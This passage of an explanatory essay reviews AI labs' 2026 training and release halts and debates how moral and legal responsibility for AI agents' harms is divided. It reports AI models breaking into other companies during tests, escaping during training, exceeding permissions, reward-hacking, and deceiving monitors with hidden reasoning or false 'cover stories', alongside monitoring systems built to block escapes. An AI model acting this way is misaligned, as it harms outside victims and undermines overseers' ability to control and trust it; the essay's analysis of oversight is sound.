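Meta has also delayed a model. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in September Meta's chief executive mentioned the delay and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. A few weeks earlier, Meta had disclosed that one of its Muse models had broken into another company during a test.

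### Anthropic's halts, with and without an incident

The day after OpenAI announced its August pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber tests and had, for several weeks, suspended its riskier RL training environments.

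Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Fortune (2026) describes a new system that scans a model's actions as it works, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person.

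Unlike the earlier cases, the two measures that Anthropic announced on 30 November were not a response to an incident. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying the delay was mainly to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic has reassigned dozens of employees to this work and is moving more than 100 others. No written rule required the delay. The restart also depends on the company's judgement, because Amodei says he will extend the delay if Anthropic is "not satisfied" with its progress by January.

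The other measure, the 14-day wait, is a fixed rule, but *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) calls it experimental and reports that it applies only to a model that "advances the frontier". Anthropic therefore has to decide which models qualify.

The table compares these halts. The company in the first column made the decision in every case.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Length | Condition for resuming | Rule or judgement |
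|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, March 2016 | Tay's abusive posts | The chatbot | Other products | Permanent, apart from an accidental return | Better ability to anticipate misuse | Judgement |
| Meta, November 2022 | Galactica's false scientific text | The public demo | Access to the weights | Permanent | Unclear | Judgement |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | GPT-4o's flattery | The update | The previous version | Permanent for that update | A corrected model | Judgement |
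| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Mainly the Hugging Face attack | RL on the latest models for deployment, and the largest RL run | Smaller runs, safety tests and products | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | New safety and security requirements in place | Judgement |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Possible Critical cyber ability in Astra | Astra work that fell short of new controls | Astra work that met them | Varied by workload | A move to more secure environments | Written threshold |
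| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Cyber tests and riskier RL environments | Other training | Several weeks for the RL environments | Security criteria for reassigned teams | Judgement |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A model's escape during training | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days, by OpenAI's count | Working fixes and more simulated attacks | Written rule for one run, judgement for the rest |
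| OpenAI, September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorised behaviour | Its release | Work on later versions, from October | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards | Judgement |
| Meta, by September 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Judgement |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | Use and sale of existing models | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | Judgement |
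| Anthropic, November 2026 | Each new model that advances the frontier | Its use in capability research | Other uses | 14 days | The end of the wait | Written rule |

### What pausing cost

Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that halting hurts them. In August, OpenAI wrote that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it later said that the September halt came "at a real competitive cost", but neither statement gives an amount. OpenAI's one published figure, 20% more computing power for monitoring, covers running models more safely, which continues after a pause ends. OpenAI made the second claim while arguing for shared standards, which gave it a reason to emphasise the disadvantages of acting alone.

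Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial in a race" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, stopping all work for six weeks would use up nearly half its lead. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as a year ago, so a six-week stop today would lose as much progress as a stop of about 12 weeks would have then. But only the pretraining of one model is on hold, and researchers can keep improving existing models and planning the next run.

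Anthropic's share price doesn't clearly show whether investors punished the company for the delay. In trading before the market opened on 24 November, the shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A spokesperson mentioned the delay in an article published that day, but the article also reported staff warnings about unreleased models. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, to $106.45, according to WPXI, but by then the delay was not new information, and the company had been on the stock market for only 11 days. Other news could have caused either the fall or the rise.

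Google's four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and late November are also weak evidence, because they show that a rival did not wait but not that it gained customers because others had halted. OpenAI had resumed training before mid-October and released new models in November. Exame (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November and that a version for everyday conversation reached ChatGPT six days later. Any harm from Anthropic's delay will probably not appear until 2027, when its next model arrives later than it otherwise would have.

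The halt most likely to have been expensive came in 2022, when Anthropic had an early version of Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and chose not to release it for fear of setting off an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's view that the decision had a clear business cost and that "probably the world gained a few months". ChatGPT then became by far the best-known AI product. Nobody can say whether Claude would have done as well if released first, but the example suggests that the cost of a delay depends heavily on its timing.

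Caution can also bring benefits. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. He says he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and that rivals then take more interest in the same practices. If he is right, a halt could offset some of its disadvantages by attracting good researchers. The evidence is his own account, and he has an obvious interest in making this claim.

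### Staff who fear the unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had become difficult, or even impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning altogether or wrote a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release the models safely.

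Some sources thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would put profits first.

Anonymous accounts deserve some weight because they fit other evidence. Safety testers had already found that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when it had information that someone was reading. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But outsiders cannot learn from anonymous accounts how often a model escapes control or how many colleagues agree, and worried employees are probably more likely than others to talk to a reporter.

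In the replies Mills reports, the companies did not dispute that the models were hard to control. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us".

Not all employees want more caution. Lotz cites a report that some people at Anthropic now expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep control. Amodei has rejected the idea and disputed the reporting.

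One option under discussion is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and sell only products those models helped build. This would prevent misuse by customers, but Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a halt to releases would not have prevented it.

### The halts nobody announced

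Companies have announced only a handful of halts, though there have been many more incidents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to Singh. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general counts 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may have stopped runs after many of these incidents, or after very few. Such stops are harder to count because, as Batra objected in 2017, researchers cancel jobs all the time, and a run stopped for safety looks much like one stopped because it was going badly.

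Companies also choose when to disclose a halt. OpenAI announced its two-week RL pause after it had ended, so nobody outside the company could comment in advance on the terms for resuming. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. Google may have suspended its tests after those break-ins without saying so, in which case a list of announced halts would make it look less careful than it was.

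It is also hard to tell whether a halt worked. If no incident follows, the repairs may have succeeded, or the next few weeks might have been uneventful anyway. But the escape on 20 September showed that the summer's repairs had left a gap.

Outside assessors could fill some of the gaps in the record. METR's agreement with OpenAI covers two assessments of the company's largest RL run, one on alignment and one on monitoring. Assessors can see monitoring systems and internal documents and talk to the engineers, depending on what each assessment needs. If METR published how often staff stopped that run, what they saw before stopping it and who allowed it to restart, outsiders could compare OpenAI's decisions with its rules.

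## Arguments about how responsibility should be divided

Even when outside assessors can establish who let a training run restart, people may disagree about who should answer for what the model did. McCabe writes in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that AI companies warn that unpredictable models make responsibility harder to assign. An older paper, *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), goes further and concludes that for some harms it would be wrong to hold anybody responsible.

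### Why nobody might be responsible

The argument starts from the premise, which most people accept, that a person is responsible for something only if they had control over it. Having control means knowing the relevant facts, being able to decide freely and having other options.

With ordinary machines, it is usually clear who had control. The maker sets out what the machine will do, in a manual or through common knowledge, and anyone who switches it on accepts responsibility for it as long as it behaves as described. For example, someone who burns down their house with a normally burning candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

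Matthias argues that learning machines upset this division because nobody can specify what they will do. Engineers can test a neural network but cannot read what it has learned. If it keeps learning in use, its surroundings also shape its behaviour, and it has to make mistakes to improve. In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait.

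The last two premises rule out the obvious remedies. People often cannot supervise these machines, because the machines may have more information than a human supervisor or act too quickly, and people won't give them up, because simpler machines cannot do the same work. This leaves harms that it would be unjust to blame anyone for.

The premise about supervision fits the events of 2026 poorly. OpenAI's on-call staff found the agents' message board about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and they could have advised stopping the test without understanding the models' weights.

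The premise about prediction is true of single actions, but developers have considerable control over how often a model misbehaves. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, cites a child-safety benchmark that covers emotional grooming and manipulation. Safety scores ranged from 0% for xAI's Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's later model, GPT-5.4, scored only 77%. Matthias argued that such statistics cannot settle who is responsible for a particular error, because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid it. But it is still fair to ask a company why its new model scores worse than its old one.

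Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. Deserving blame requires control, but owing compensation often doesn't. At most, the argument shows that nobody deserves blame for certain harms. Somebody may still have to compensate the victims and prevent similar harms.

Blaming the model would not fill the responsibility gap either. RBC-Ukraine describes a paper in a Royal Society journal that lists six abilities a system would need to be responsible for its own actions. The systems in two incidents from 2026 lacked at least three. People outside the systems had set their goals and rules and could change or cancel them. The researchers warn that blaming such a machine could let the organisations behind it escape responsibility.

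### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Many critics reply that a developer can be responsible without having foreseen the exact act. Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025) points out that everyone in the industry knows that models fabricate and perform poorly when conditions differ from their training data. It argues that anyone who knows this has a duty to anticipate such failures, watch for them and respond. The article draws on the business ethicist Daryl Koehn, who holds that people should judge a company more gently for a truly unforeseeable outcome, but that the company still has duties afterwards. California has adopted a similar position. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that a defendant there can no longer argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

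Whether developers could have foreseen a harm depends on how broadly it is described, and the right breadth is hard to decide. If the description is "An AI model may do something bad", they could have foreseen every incident. "Hundreds of agents will organise themselves through a software store" fits only one incident, which nobody foresaw. A reasonable test is whether an engineer given the description beforehand would have known what precaution to take. "An agent may look for a way onto the internet" passes, because the engineer would have known to check the connection. By this test, the break-in at the invented mail-order business was foreseeable, but the goblins in OpenAI's models probably were not.

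### Choosing to take the risk

If nobody can predict what a system will do, deciding to use it may itself be the wrongful act. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter on military AI, takes this view. It argues that any accountability gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, and that the real danger is people using a machine's output as "moral insulation". DT Next's editorial *Product liability* applies the same idea to AI companies, arguing that if they cannot trust a program to stay within the law, they should not release it. In July 2026 the relevant choice was to run a test, since some of the models involved had never been released.

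This reply works only when the risk was unreasonable. Matthias describes a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. A false alarm harms a healthy patient, but the designers seem to have chosen well. Nobody deserves blame for it, and it isn't obvious that this is a moral problem. The patient needs a second test and perhaps some compensation.

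Blame for a choice can differ from blame for its result. Suppose two companies release equally risky models after equally careless reviews, and only one model hurts anybody. If the wrong lies in the choice, the companies deserve the same blame. Many people would put more blame on the company whose model did the harm, but judging the choice alone doesn't justify that difference.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

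An organisation could accept responsibility for an AI agent beforehand without knowing exactly what it will do, as dog owners already do for their dogs. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard that sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody can answer for them. Under this proposal, New York City's chatbot for small businesses, which wrongly told owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, is like a Pomeranian, so the city has to correct the chatbot's mistakes and compensate anyone it harms. A system that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which has an owner but needs stricter rules. An open model that thousands of people have copied and modified is like a fox, mostly harmless and hard to control.

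The scheme takes its last category from medieval England, where people tried to eliminate wolves because they were dangerous and beyond anyone's control. An agent that had escaped from its developer and kept itself running would seem to belong in this category.

Accepting responsibility in advance settles who pays and who must take precautions, but not who deserves blame, because promising to cover a loss does not make someone guilty of causing it. Such an arrangement is fair only if the person has enough power and money to keep the promise. Otherwise a company could name a junior employee as the "owner" of an AI agent while her managers keep making the important decisions.

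### Many hands

Matthias worried about cases in which nobody had enough control. In large organisations, control is more often spread across many people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s. So many officials or engineers contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible, and each contributor can blame another.

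*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) gives the example of a lawsuit alleging that the American insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to deny care that physicians had approved. The lawsuit also alleges that the company knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time and expected fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The engineers, the company and the case managers can each attribute the decision to someone or something else.

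Thompson argued that officials should answer for their own contributions, according to what they did and knew. He rejected both the idea that only the person at the top is responsible and the idea that the whole organisation is responsible but nobody in it is. Blame does not have to add up to 100%. If two technicians were each supposed to check a connection and neither did, both can be fully to blame. Asking for each party's share of the blame can therefore be misleading. It does make sense to ask what share of the compensation each party should pay, because the victim lost a particular sum and the payments have to add up to it.

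When many people contributed to a failure, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this person a "moral crumple zone" if they had limited control over the automated system that failed. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person in this position absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

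Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A stuck valve was draining the cooling water, but no instrument in the control room showed the water level directly. Operators thought there was too much water in the system and shut off the emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. The first failure began with a clogged filter. Filters of that kind had caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with the problem.

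### The test drive in Tempe

Elish opens with a then-unfinished case, in which an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed. According to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019), she was watching a television programme on her phone. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car.

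The National Transportation Safety Board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, according to Insurance Journal (2019). But its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision the last link in a long chain of decisions by a company that had not made safety its top priority. Automotive Fleet's *'Inadequate Safety Culture' to Blame for Uber's Automated Vehicle Crash* (2019) reports that the board also listed Uber's safety culture, Herzberg's impairment and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

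Only the operator, Vasquez, faced prosecution. An Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019) reports. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

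Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she had more than limited control. The safety board thought that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, so she deserved some blame. But Uber also had control, because it chose to test an unfinished system on a public road with the car's own braking disabled, and relied on a person to stay alert through hours in which nothing happened. Uber reportedly settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*), but Vasquez in effect took the public blame.

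OpenAI's on-call staff could easily have ended up in the same position. They gave the bad advice in June 2026, so an investigator who looked only for the last human mistake would stop with them, even though other people had trained the models, chosen a benchmark full of impossible tasks and switched off the classifiers.

### Five layers of human choice

In a *PNAS* article, Hilbert argues that responsibility extends beyond the person most directly involved. He concedes that developers cannot predict what a model will produce, but says people remain responsible because they make deliberate choices at every stage. He divides these choices into five layers: the objective, training, deployment, instructions and continuing care.

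Hilbert compares a model to a die. The maker of a die with the same number on every face knows what it will show, while the maker of an ordinary die chooses the possible results and their odds but no particular roll. If five identical rolls in a row would cause damage, the maker can foresee that risk by calculating its probability before selling the die, and a clear warning might shift responsibility to the user. Hilbert gives the chance as 0.01%, which is right for a number chosen beforehand, but for a run of any number it is about 0.08%.

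At each layer, Hilbert asks whether a party made the choice, whether the choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility that party therefore bears. The more specifically someone intended the outcome, the more responsible they are. The table applies the layers to the invented break-in at the mail-order business.

| Layer | Who chose | Relevant choices |
|---|---|---|
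| Objective | Developer | Whether to reward only success, or also penalise leaving the permitted area |
| Training | Developer | How to build the model's skill and persistence, and how to respond to any earlier escapes |
| Deployment | Testing firm, hired by the developer | Using an old network template without checking its connections |
| Instructions | Testing firm | Confining the model to the practice network |
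| Continuing care | Both companies | Whether anyone watched the run and could stop it |

The testing firm made the choice closest to the harm, since the open route made this kind of break-in foreseeable. Its written instructions count in its favour. The developer's share still depends mainly on whether it knew of earlier escapes. The table also draws attention away from the engineer, the person closest to the harm.

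The method does not produce a number, so one reader could give the testing firm 80% of the responsibility and another 50%, and the method offers no way to tell which is wrong. Hilbert acknowledges that dividing responsibility among several companies is one of four gaps remaining in the law. The layers also don't include evaluators, who have to count as deployers during a test.

A deeper problem is that Hilbert's argument relies heavily on the word "intention". Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it was nonsense to deny intending the means to one's chosen end. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, not OpenAI, chose the means, after receiving instructions that allowed only one specified flaw. Hilbert omits those instructions, writing that the operator had given the model no task except to score well.

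His conclusion can still hold despite this objection, because OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating and out-of-bounds probing. Nobody wanted this, but it resulted from human choices at the training layer. The argument then depends on foreseeability and care. People set the objective of every machine-learning system, but that shows only that they are among the causes of what it does, which is the weakest of the four senses of responsibility.

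Hilbert thinks the chain of human choices would break only if a system could replace its own objective with goals that didn't come from any human input, and he says no existing system can. Many models score other models during training, which lengthens the chain without breaking it. Recursive self-improvement could make the chain very long, and a developer several generations of models earlier might have had little idea of what it was causing.

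### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

Economists usually ask which division of responsibility would minimize the total cost of accidents and precautions. In *Position*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues start similarly, by asking who is best able to prevent harm from AI agents and what reasonable care would involve.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, so the expected harm is $100,000. The developer can take a precaution that costs $20,000, and the deployer can take one that costs $60,000. Either precaution cuts the chance to 0.2%, and both together cut it to 0.1%.

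| Who takes a precaution | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer only | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Deployer only | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Both | $80,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

The developer alone should act, because the deployer's precaution would cost $60,000 and prevent only another $10,000 of expected harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party in the developer's position the "cheapest cost avoider".

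If the developer has to pay for any harm, it will spend $20,000 to reduce its expected bill by $80,000. If only the deployer has to pay, the developer has no reason to spend anything, so the deployer spends $60,000 on its own precaution. Including the $20,000 of expected harm that remains in either case, the total is then $80,000 instead of $40,000. Both would be better off if the deployer paid the developer between $20,000 and $60,000 to take the cheaper precaution. Such a bargain is hard to reach if the deployer does not know what the developer could do, or if thousands of small deployers would each have to negotiate.

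The liability shares need not be exact. If each party had to pay half of any harm, the developer would still act, because spending $20,000 would save it $40,000, but the deployer would not, because spending $60,000 would save it at most $40,000. In this example, any developer's share above 25% gives the best result. Two people applying the five layers could therefore assign the developer 30% and 60% and still create the same incentives.

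Responsibility can also be divided by how much each party contributes, rather than by who can prevent harm most cheaply. The Shapley value measures a party's contribution as what it adds to a joint result, averaged over every order in which the parties could join. The developer's precaution prevents $80,000 of expected harm if the developer acts first, but only a further $10,000 if the deployer has already acted, for an average of $45,000. The deployer's figures are identical, so the two get equal credit, although one precaution costs three times as much as the other.

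The credits are equal because this calculation counts only the harm that each party can prevent. If it also subtracts the cost of precautions and lets the two parties choose the best plan together, the developer alone can save $60,000, the deployer alone $20,000, and the pair $60,000. The developer's credit is then $50,000 and the deployer's is $10,000, so anyone who uses the Shapley value still has to decide what to measure.

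Equal credit reflects the deployer's responsibility, which the cheapest-precaution rule can hide. If the deployer knows that the developer has done nothing, its own $60,000 precaution is worth taking, because it prevents $80,000 of expected harm. A deployer that knows this and still does nothing cannot excuse itself by saying that the developer could have acted more cheaply.

### When the harm is larger than the company

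Liability works as an incentive only if the company can pay. Suppose the developer in the example has assets of $2 million. After a $10 million accident, it would lose everything and the victims would not be compensated for the other $8 million. Its expected loss is therefore $20,000 without the precaution and $4,000 with it. It will not spend $20,000 on the precaution to save $16,000, although doing so would prevent $80,000 of expected harm. In this example, the incentive fails for any developer with assets of less than $2.5 million.

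Large companies face the same problem with larger accidents. Few could pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that count as severe harm in OpenAI's framework, and human extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive to take precautions against medium-sized harms. If the small developer had to insure against the full $10 million, and the insurer could check whether it had taken the precaution, a fair premium would fall from $100,000 to $20,000, so the developer would gain by spending the $20,000 on the precaution. For harms too large for any insurer to cover, somebody has to require the precaution directly or stop the activity before the accident.

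### What employees, evaluators and academics owe

Individual researchers rarely have enough money for liability to matter much, so their responsibility consists mostly of duties. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) observes that the debate about AI concentrates on who caused a harm and must pay for it, and to a lesser extent on who must justify their actions. The duty of care gets less attention, though it is the kind of responsibility researchers can act on while they work.

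An employee usually sees problems early but has little power to stop them. She owes her employer honest work and confidentiality, but those duties don't require her to help it expose outsiders to serious danger. At the least, she should report what she sees to someone who can act, and keep a record of having done so. The threshold for reporting should be low. In the earlier invented example, after one breakout there was about a 20% chance that the model was broadly disposed to exceed its permissions. That is ample reason to report the problem inside the company, though not to accuse anyone in public.

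Refusing to work on something demands more of an employee, who may reasonably think that her employer will just replace her. This is a weaker excuse when many colleagues have the same worry, because they can refuse together. Sharma (2025) argues for making AI engineering a profession, with a duty to third parties and more power to resist large technology companies. Engineers who followed accepted professional practice would also have some protection against malpractice claims. A professional rule would help with replacement, because the next engineer would be under the same rule. It would help less if the companies' own senior engineers wrote the rules.

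An outside evaluator is more independent, but its contract limits what it can see. It must run its own tests safely and report bad results as plainly as good ones. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that outsiders can hardly check developers' claims about their own safety, and argues that developers have a duty to document and disclose their practices. An evaluator that accepts narrow terms should therefore say what it could not examine, as METR's and Redwood's investigators did at OpenAI. They understandably worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, but an evaluator that softens a finding to keep its access gives readers false reassurance, which may be worse than no report. If a developer insists on terms that would hide a serious danger, the evaluator should turn down the work.

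Academics usually have no say over what a company trains, but they have nearly complete control over what they publish. Williams-Jones (2026), in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, argues that asking only about researchers' intentions misses the risks that arise as their work circulates and others repurpose it. An academic who finds an easy way to make a model stop refusing dangerous requests may want only to expose the weakness, but she can foresee that others will use the method. She should tell the developer before publishing and give it time to respond. If the model's weights are already public, the developer cannot fix the copies people have downloaded, so she has a stronger reason to leave the working code out of her paper. Publication is hard to undo, so waiting has the same value as it does for a company deciding whether to release a model's weights.

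The duty to report grows mainly with knowledge, because almost anyone can report. It is strongest for someone who knows something that nobody else is likely to pass on. The investigators in the Gelsinger trial were in that position, since they knew of dangers that the volunteer did not. The duty to stop grows with power, because nobody can be obliged to order a halt without the means to do so. A junior researcher who has warned three managers and can do no more deserves much less blame than a manager who ignored her.

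People with power have a duty to find out what is happening. If duties depended only on what people already knew, managers could protect themselves by not asking. OpenAI's incident leaders had the authority to stop the tests in early July 2026, but they had not grasped what the on-call staff had found. The staff should have reported it more forcefully, and the leaders should have made sure that such findings would reach them.

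## How laws, contracts and courts divide liability

A court would have to decide whether OpenAI owed the victims of the July 2026 events anything and, for the tests that Irregular built, how to divide the damages between the two companies. No law in force in the United States or the European Union specifies how to do this for AI agents, so judges have to adapt rules that earlier judges developed for careless people and faulty goods. The court would rarely have to decide whether OpenAI's on-call staff or their managers were more to blame, because an employer is normally liable for the carelessness of both.

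### What a claimant has to prove

Most victims would start with a negligence claim, which requires showing that the defendant breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the loss. If the AI system did something unexpected, the victim must show that a reasonable company would have foreseen that kind of harm, but need not show that anyone foresaw the particular act.

It is harder to say what a reasonable company would have done. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, says courts will probably require people harmed by AI to prove negligence, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Negligence is difficult to prove while norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. Another law professor, Anat Lior, says a court can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That works because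 everybody knows how a careful driver treats a red light, whereas there is much less agreement about how a careful developer isolates a test.

The type of loss can also defeat a claim. In much of the United States, a business suing for negligence cannot recover financial losses unless it also suffered physical damage or had a special relationship with the defendant. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule against businesses that had lost customers during a months-long gas leak near Los Angeles. The same rule might bar a claim by the invented mail-order business, which lost three days' trade after a model broke into its server.

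Under strict product liability, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. However, Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that since 1998 the American Law Institute's influential guidance to judges has recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is close to a negligence test. The claimant usually has to identify a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. For a model, that might mean different training or a better monitor, and the evidence would be in the developer's records.

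A third route is to treat an AI agent like a human agent. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*, a principal is liable for an agent if the principal gave it authority, if an outsider reasonably believed it had authority, or if the principal knowingly accepted the benefits afterwards. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer against its instructions doesn't fit any of these well. An employer can be liable even for an employee who disobeys instructions, if the act was closely enough connected with the job, but courts have not settled whether that rule applies to software.

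The law firm Dickinson Wright's guide *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that the leading American summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent. The guide's conclusion that "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does" goes a little too far. A company cannot blame its tool, but the owner of an ordinary tool isn't automatically liable for every accident with it, and the claimant may still have to prove carelessness.

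When several parties are at fault, the way they share liability matters most if one of them cannot pay. Suppose a court values the mail-order business's loss at $100,000 and finds the testing firm 70% at fault and the developer 30%. Under several liability, each pays only its own share, so if the testing firm is bankrupt, the business gets $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the business can collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which must then try to recover $70,000 from the testing firm. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses and several liability to harms such as pain and suffering. The court could also reduce the award because the business used a weak password.

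### What European law adds

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how it might change by learning after its sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

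Several rules make proof easier for claimants. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the company then has to rebut it.

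A company's main defence against liability is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control. This means the knowledge available to anyone, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Researchers have documented agents looking for ways onto the internet, so the defence would probably fail for an agent that did so in 2027. It would be stronger for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had reported. Member states may abolish the defence in their own law.

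Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so it does little for companies that an AI agent has harmed. Neither Hugging Face nor the mail-order business could use it. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Where the directive applies, companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and no contract can exclude their liability to the injured person.

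The AI Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer of an AI system, but does not set who must pay compensation. Its most detailed rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must manage the risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and keep logs. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend use and tell the provider. According to Axios, these more consequential rules have not yet taken effect.

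A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, an employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants would take on all the provider's duties. The original provider has to supply information and help, unless it had clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. For general-purpose models, Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training, a threshold few deployers will reach.

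A breach of the AI Act does not by itself entitle a victim to compensation, although it may trigger the directive's presumption of a defect. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with negligence claims. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of duty had caused what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. If an agent breaks into a European company's server, the company therefore has to rely on whichever country's national law applies.

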